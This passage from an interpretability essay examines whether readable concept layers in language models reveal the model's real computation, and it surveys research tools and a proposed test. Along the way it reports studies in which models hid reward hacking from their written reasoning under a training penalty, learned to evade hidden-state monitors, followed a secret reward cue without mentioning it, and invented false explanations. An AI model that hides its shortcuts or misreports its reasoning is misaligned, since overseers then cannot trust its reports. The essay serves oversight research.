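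The strongest remaining part of the objection is that the 32 layers before the module could determine the answer on one basis and produce a hidden state in which the module detects other, plausible concepts. This would be like the officer who decides based on the postcode but ticks "income too low".

### What happened without the true labels

Guide Labs tried to keep names and effects together by feeding correct labels into the module during training. In this method, called teacher forcing, the module sometimes ignores its own activations and builds the known part from the labels on the passage:

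known part = sum of the embeddings of all concepts with a label

The model then predicts words using this substitute. At the start of training, the module always uses the labels, because its own activations are still unreliable. Later, it uses the labels only some of the time.

Teacher forcing also limits leakage, because training on word prediction can change an activation but not a correct label. If "dessert" is on in exactly the passages about dessert, its embedding can improve word prediction only by favouring words that are common in those passages.

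An experiment by Guide Labs suggests that continuing to give the module the true labels during training greatly improves known concept alignment, the metric in which a language model rates how well a concept's name fits the tokens its embedding favours. When the module kept receiving the true labels half the time, alignment rose to about 3.7 out of 5. When training phased the labels out, alignment stalled near 2.6. Capability did not differ between the schedules.

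So the poorly aligned model could do its main task just as well. Training on word prediction alone evidently did little to keep each embedding close to its name, and anyone who looked only at capability scores would have missed the difference. This supports the forum poster's suspicion that a model can have a labeled concept layer and still use its concepts in ways that don't fit the labels well. It also shows that developers can reduce this mismatch without making the model less capable.

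The better alignment also seems to last. Guide Labs removed the true labels in mid-training, and alignment was 3.77 at the end of that stage, about the same as before it. The model may need the labels mainly while its concepts are forming. But mid-training used only an eighth as many tokens as pretraining, so this is limited evidence about much longer training without labels.

The alignment score is also only a partial test of truthfulness, because it is based on a concept's embedding and not on what activates the concept. A "sports" concept that also encoded gender could still get a high score.

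### Penalising what people can read

The concept loss rewards a readout for matching a description. A developer might also penalise a readout for revealing something undesirable, which would more directly encourage hiding it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident in one training run at Google, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning.

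The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model's reasoning used words related to hacking. Yet features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

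To estimate roughly how misleading the reasoning became, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew by 26%, in line with those features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have seen a small improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

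In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from a single small comparison. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This result does not carry over directly to Steerling-8B's concept loss, which doesn't discourage any particular concept. It would become relevant if a developer added a training penalty for activating a concept such as "deception". The model could reduce the penalty by deceiving people less often, or the small network that computes the concept's activation could stop responding to deception while the rest of the model continued as before.

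In Steerling-8B, suppressing a concept's activation might barely affect the model's performance, because the residual would make up for it. Hiding something in written reasoning can be harder, because later tokens depend on that text and the model may need it to solve the problem. It could therefore be easier to keep information out of a concept layer with a residual than out of a chain of thought. This is an inference from the architecture, and only an experiment could show how often training would suppress activations this way.

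Keeping the concept loss on would offer some protection, since it would penalise the model for failing to activate "deception" on text with that label. But this would work only where the annotator recognised the deception. A model could learn to activate the concept for a story about a swindler but not when telling a convincing lie itself.

Guide Labs' proposal to suppress concepts while the model generates text avoids this particular pressure, because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the company used an audit to choose which concepts to suppress, the model could not learn from the audit. The pressure would return if developers trained the model further, rewarding it for passing the same audit.

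Training can also teach models to hide a behaviour from some monitors of their hidden states, although other monitors still detect it. This does not show that models would learn to do this without being trained specifically for it.

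## Which designs would constrain or expose the earlier layers?

A readable last layer leaves four gaps. Information can reach later tokens through the key-value cache, or reach the head through an unlabelled residual. Graded activations can carry more information than their labels describe. Training can change how a model uses a concept until the name no longer fits. Several designs narrow one or two of these gaps, but researchers have tried some of these designs only on image classifiers.

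### Moving the readable layer upstream

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, insert readable layers in the middle of an existing model. They cut the model in two and run the name or description of each concept through the lower half, which gives one direction per concept. The concept layer then does two calculations on each hidden state h:

concept values = M h

new state = M⁺ (M h)

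M has one concept direction in each row, so each value measures how strongly h points along that direction. M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, turns the values back into a hidden state that matches h as closely as the concepts allow. The upper half receives only this new state, with no residual, so the layer discards whatever the concept directions can't express. A short training phase then adapts the upper half to its new input. The lower half stays fixed, because changing it would change what the concept directions mean.

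A second concept layer could be placed halfway up the model, with the layers above it working only from its output. In the lending office, this would be like adding a second form halfway through the process and having a new officer continue from that form alone. If the layer acts at every token, all the keys and values above it are computed from its output. The layers below can still exchange unread information, so this design would at best halve the longest unread stretch.

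Bidusa and Markovitch tested the method on a six-layer encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers and doesn't write text. Adding one or two concept layers, each with 100 concepts taken from Wikipedia's categories, barely changed its accuracy at sorting news stories, reviews and encyclopedia entries. The modified model gave the same answer as the original 93% to 99% of the time. But a hundred graded values can easily hold enough information to sort text into such broad categories, and choosing the next word of a text requires much more.

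The length of the concept list also matters. Each of the encoder's hidden states has 384 numbers, so 384 independent concept directions would be enough to reproduce every state exactly. The layer would then discard no information, regardless of how the concepts were labeled.

A related failure affects many image classifiers. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier amounts to a single linear map, so training can find the same solution it would have found without concepts. Such models scored over 85% on a set of 100 image classes even when their concepts were random strings like "hboxpfschan". To fix this, the researchers add a nonlinear step to the network that computes the concepts and train that network to match concept scores from a separate model.

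### Limiting what the concepts can carry

Rounding activations to yes or no is the simplest way to reduce their spare capacity. How much accuracy this loses seems to depend on how complete the concept list is. Park lost almost no accuracy with all 112 bird attributes, but *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loss as significant. Rounding would also leave a lot of capacity in a model like Steerling-8B, where the choice of 32 known concepts could still carry up to 364 bits.

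Another option is to let each decision use only a few concepts. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, replace one long list with a tree of short ones. Given a photograph of a cat, their model first uses concepts such as "fur texture" to choose between animals and vehicles. It then uses different concepts to narrow down the type of animal, and others again to separate cats from dogs and horses. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along this path:

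P(cat) = P(animal) × P(domesticated, if an animal) × P(cat, if domesticated)

In the tree, concepts about vehicles can't influence the choice between a cat and a dog. On a dataset with ten object classes, the tree used about 7 concepts per class and a flat concept model used about 58, with similar accuracy.

To test how much the meaning of the concepts mattered, Wang and Paschke replaced them with random dictionary phrases. The flat model still scored 89.2% on the ten objects, while the tree fell from 91.6% to 76.5%, so the tree depended more on having suitable concepts. But on a harder dataset with 200 classes, the tree scored 64.9% with random phrases and 70.8% with real concepts, so most of its accuracy there did not require meaningful names. The tree also works from the output of a large pretrained image network and does not show any of the steps inside that network.

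Caption bottleneck models address the drift between a concept's label and its use by training the captioning model and the classifier separately. A pretrained model describes each image in several captions, and a program removes the class names. A second model learns to identify the class from the captions alone. Because the captioning model is never trained on the classifier's errors, training can't teach it to encode extra information in its wording.

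Cagliyan and colleagues call this design leakage-free by construction, which seems too strong. The caption writer may have habits, such as using "sleek" more often for one species, and the classifier can learn to rely on them. The captions also don't show how the caption writer recognised what it describes. But the method makes the classifier easy to correct. When the researchers took captions of the birds the classifier most often confused and added one phrase typical of the right species, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. Choosing that phrase required knowing the right answer, so this result measures how the classifier responds to corrections, not how accurate it is without them.

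A language version might have one model write notes and a separately trained model answer from those notes alone. Ordinary chain of thought is less strict because the same model writes and reads the notes, and it can also use its cached activations.

### Making the computation itself easier to trace

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole computation instead of adding a readable layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

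The researchers trained small language models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model relies on that circuit.

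The quotation-mark circuit is an example of a readable key-value route. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as the key and the second as the value. At the end of the string, the current token's query matches the key at the opening mark, and the head copies the type of mark forward. The entire circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. A readout of the last layer would show the model's choice of mark, but not where it came from.

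Understanding a circuit can also help researchers predict a model's mistakes. The researchers found that one model tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that average, and the model did start closing such lists incorrectly. Very long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

This level of detail is hard to extend to large models. Interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, but that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

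Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so they also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. If this worked at scale, developers could use sparse models to study ordinary ones.

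| Design | Gap it narrows | Tried on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module with no residual | Unlabelled residual | A language model with 1.5 billion parameters | HellaSwag score of 0.31 instead of 0.36 |
| Concept layers in the middle | Key-value route and unlabelled residual | A six-layer text encoder | Up to 0.3 points of accuracy, or 3.1 without retraining the final classifier |
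| Yes-or-no concepts | Spare capacity | Image classifiers | 0.2 points with 112 bird attributes |
| Tree of concepts | Spare capacity | Image classifiers | 3 to 10 points, compared with a linear classifier on the same image data |
| Separately trained stages joined by text | Drift between label and use | Image classifiers | 7 points on birds and 15 on flowers, compared with a stronger image-based concept model |
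| Mostly zero weights | Key-value route, by making it traceable | Small language models for Python code | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |

The performance losses come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the designs. Only the first and last rows involve models that write text, and both show substantial losses. Concept layers in the middle seem to reduce performance only slightly, but that result comes from an encoder and doesn't show how much a text generator would lose.

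### Reading the middle layers directly

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and build tools to read its hidden states. The logit lens applies the head to earlier layers, and a tuned lens first applies a small learned translation to each layer's states so that they better match the head's input format. Both can express a state only as a mixture of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The word directions that Gurnee and colleagues used to find "spider" in middle layers are also tied to a vocabulary, and they did not reveal the model's count of characters in a line until someone asked about it.

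Circuit tracing goes further by showing which features influence others. Lindsey and colleagues used it to find the step from Dallas to Texas. They replaced the feed-forward parts with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature detected at one layer can write directly to all later ones. This keeps the diagrams small but can hide real steps.

A small hand-built network shows how this happens. It takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce the network's output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, the transcoder's first-layer features acted as a lookup table for whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. The real network, however, fails if its second-layer neuron is deleted.

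The transcoder's training encouraged this shortcut. It penalised active features, but letting an already active feature write to one more layer cost very little.

The same problem may affect real models. When Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell", a cross-layer transcoder suggests that the model has simply memorised the text. Transcoders with separate features for each layer also show a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering that feature changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model seems to use a step that the cross-layer transcoder omits. But the complete circuit is unknown, and this is only one example.

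Gao and colleagues also point out that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. This limitation matters here because attention lets information bypass the last layer.

### Turning hidden states into text

Some newer tools describe hidden states in sentences. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained two networks to read hidden states from near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. An encoder reduces each hidden state to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions using only those concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to keep information useful for many questions.

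In one test, the researchers asked Llama for very large prime numbers and secretly supplied the answers. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint, but it did so most often when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and gave it the full hidden state. In another test, which used prompts designed to get around Llama's safety training, removing the limit more than tripled the detection of one type of prompt. So even a readable layer in the middle of a model can leave out the information an auditor most needs.

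Separate evidence is also needed to show that the information in the decoder's answers affects the model. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's answers mentioned dates in about 30% of such cases. Earlier research had corrected this mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates, which is good reason to believe that those neurons contribute to it. When Llama refused dangerous requests, the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. Concepts related to law were also active, but no comparable experiment has shown that they caused the refusals.

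In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model describes a hidden state in ordinary text, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from that description. The method has no fixed list of concepts. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

The two models could develop a hidden code, since they train together and one receives what the other writes. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

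They also tested whether a description captured something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 received instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its hidden states did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt a hidden state from each version and added the difference between the two states to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

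Individual statements in these descriptions are much less reliable. Many are false claims about the text the model is reading, and longer training did not make these errors less common. General themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, are more likely to be true.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) examines what these tools miss. The study used Qwen3-8B and models derived from it, some of which had learned to keep a word secret. An autoencoder that read layer 24 sometimes missed words that it could detect in earlier layers, and a version that read 28 layers recovered more of them.

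Extra layers did not help with a test closer to why a model gives an answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got that last question wrong, they checked whether removing the mark would have changed its answer, then asked a judge to work this out from the description. The judge's accuracy did not improve after early training, whichever version of the reader they used. The researchers suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor who wants to know that may have to change the input and run the model again.

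These readers might also infer the surrounding text and describe it, ignoring everything else in the hidden state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence against this for secret words. Three versions of a model, each with a different secret, read identical text, and the reader gave three different answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered most such secrets by describing how a model's hidden states differed from those of the original model.

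Recovering a series of steps is harder. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested the available readers for open models on mathematics problems that the models had to answer immediately. It concluded that the readers could reveal the reasoning "possibly, but definitely not reliably". Some descriptions contained a sensible formula and the right intermediate number, but the reader might have recognised the problem and worked out those steps itself. Among 763 wrong answers from Gemma, only two descriptions explained the mistake reasonably clearly.

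### A test with known hidden steps

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the model's secret or its answer but not every step in between. A more decisive test would use models with known hidden steps, built so that nobody could guess those steps from the text.

Suppose researchers teach two small models facts about an invented town where everyone wears a coloured badge. The first model learns each person's team and each team's colour. The second learns each person's street and each street's colour. The researchers choose the facts so that a person's team and street always have the same colour. They train both models to answer questions about some people's badges without writing any steps, then test them on the other people. Asked about Ana, both models answer "green", but the first uses "chess team" as its intermediate step and the second uses "Mill Road".

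The researchers would first have to confirm that the models use these routes. Replacing "chess team" with "rowing team" in the first model's hidden states should change its answer to the rowing team's colour. The same edit should not change the second model's answer. The researchers would exclude questions that failed this check.

Each model would have a concept layer before its head, with a named concept for every team, street and colour, so that a missing label could not explain a failure. The researchers would compare the last-layer concepts at every token with the output of a reader of the middle layers. With 20 teams and 20 streets, a random guess among the 40 would be right 2.5% of the time. Because the questions and answers are the same for both models, a readout that finds teams in one and streets in the other must be using information from inside the models.

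If both readouts recovered the steps, the last layer would reveal more of the earlier computation than its architecture requires. If only the middle-layer reader recovered them, the last layer would omit some of the steps despite having a suitable vocabulary. If only the last-layer readout recovered them, that would suggest a fault in the middle-layer reader, since the information must have come from earlier layers. If both failed, the earlier edits would still show that the steps existed, and a probe could help locate them.

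A second version could test whether a readable layer limits the computation as well as showing it. The researchers would remove all the street concepts and retrain the second model. With a concept layer only before the head, the model should still be able to use streets in its earlier layers. They would then place a concept layer with no residual between the step that finds the street and the step that finds the colour. If the model could no longer learn the task, the layer would be limiting its reasoning. If it learned the task and edits showed that it still used streets, other concepts must be carrying the street information.

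The researchers could also put the street concepts back and penalise the second model whenever a street appears in its last layer. The street might disappear from that layer without any change in how the model finds the colour. Repeating the edits to the middle layers would show whether that had happened.
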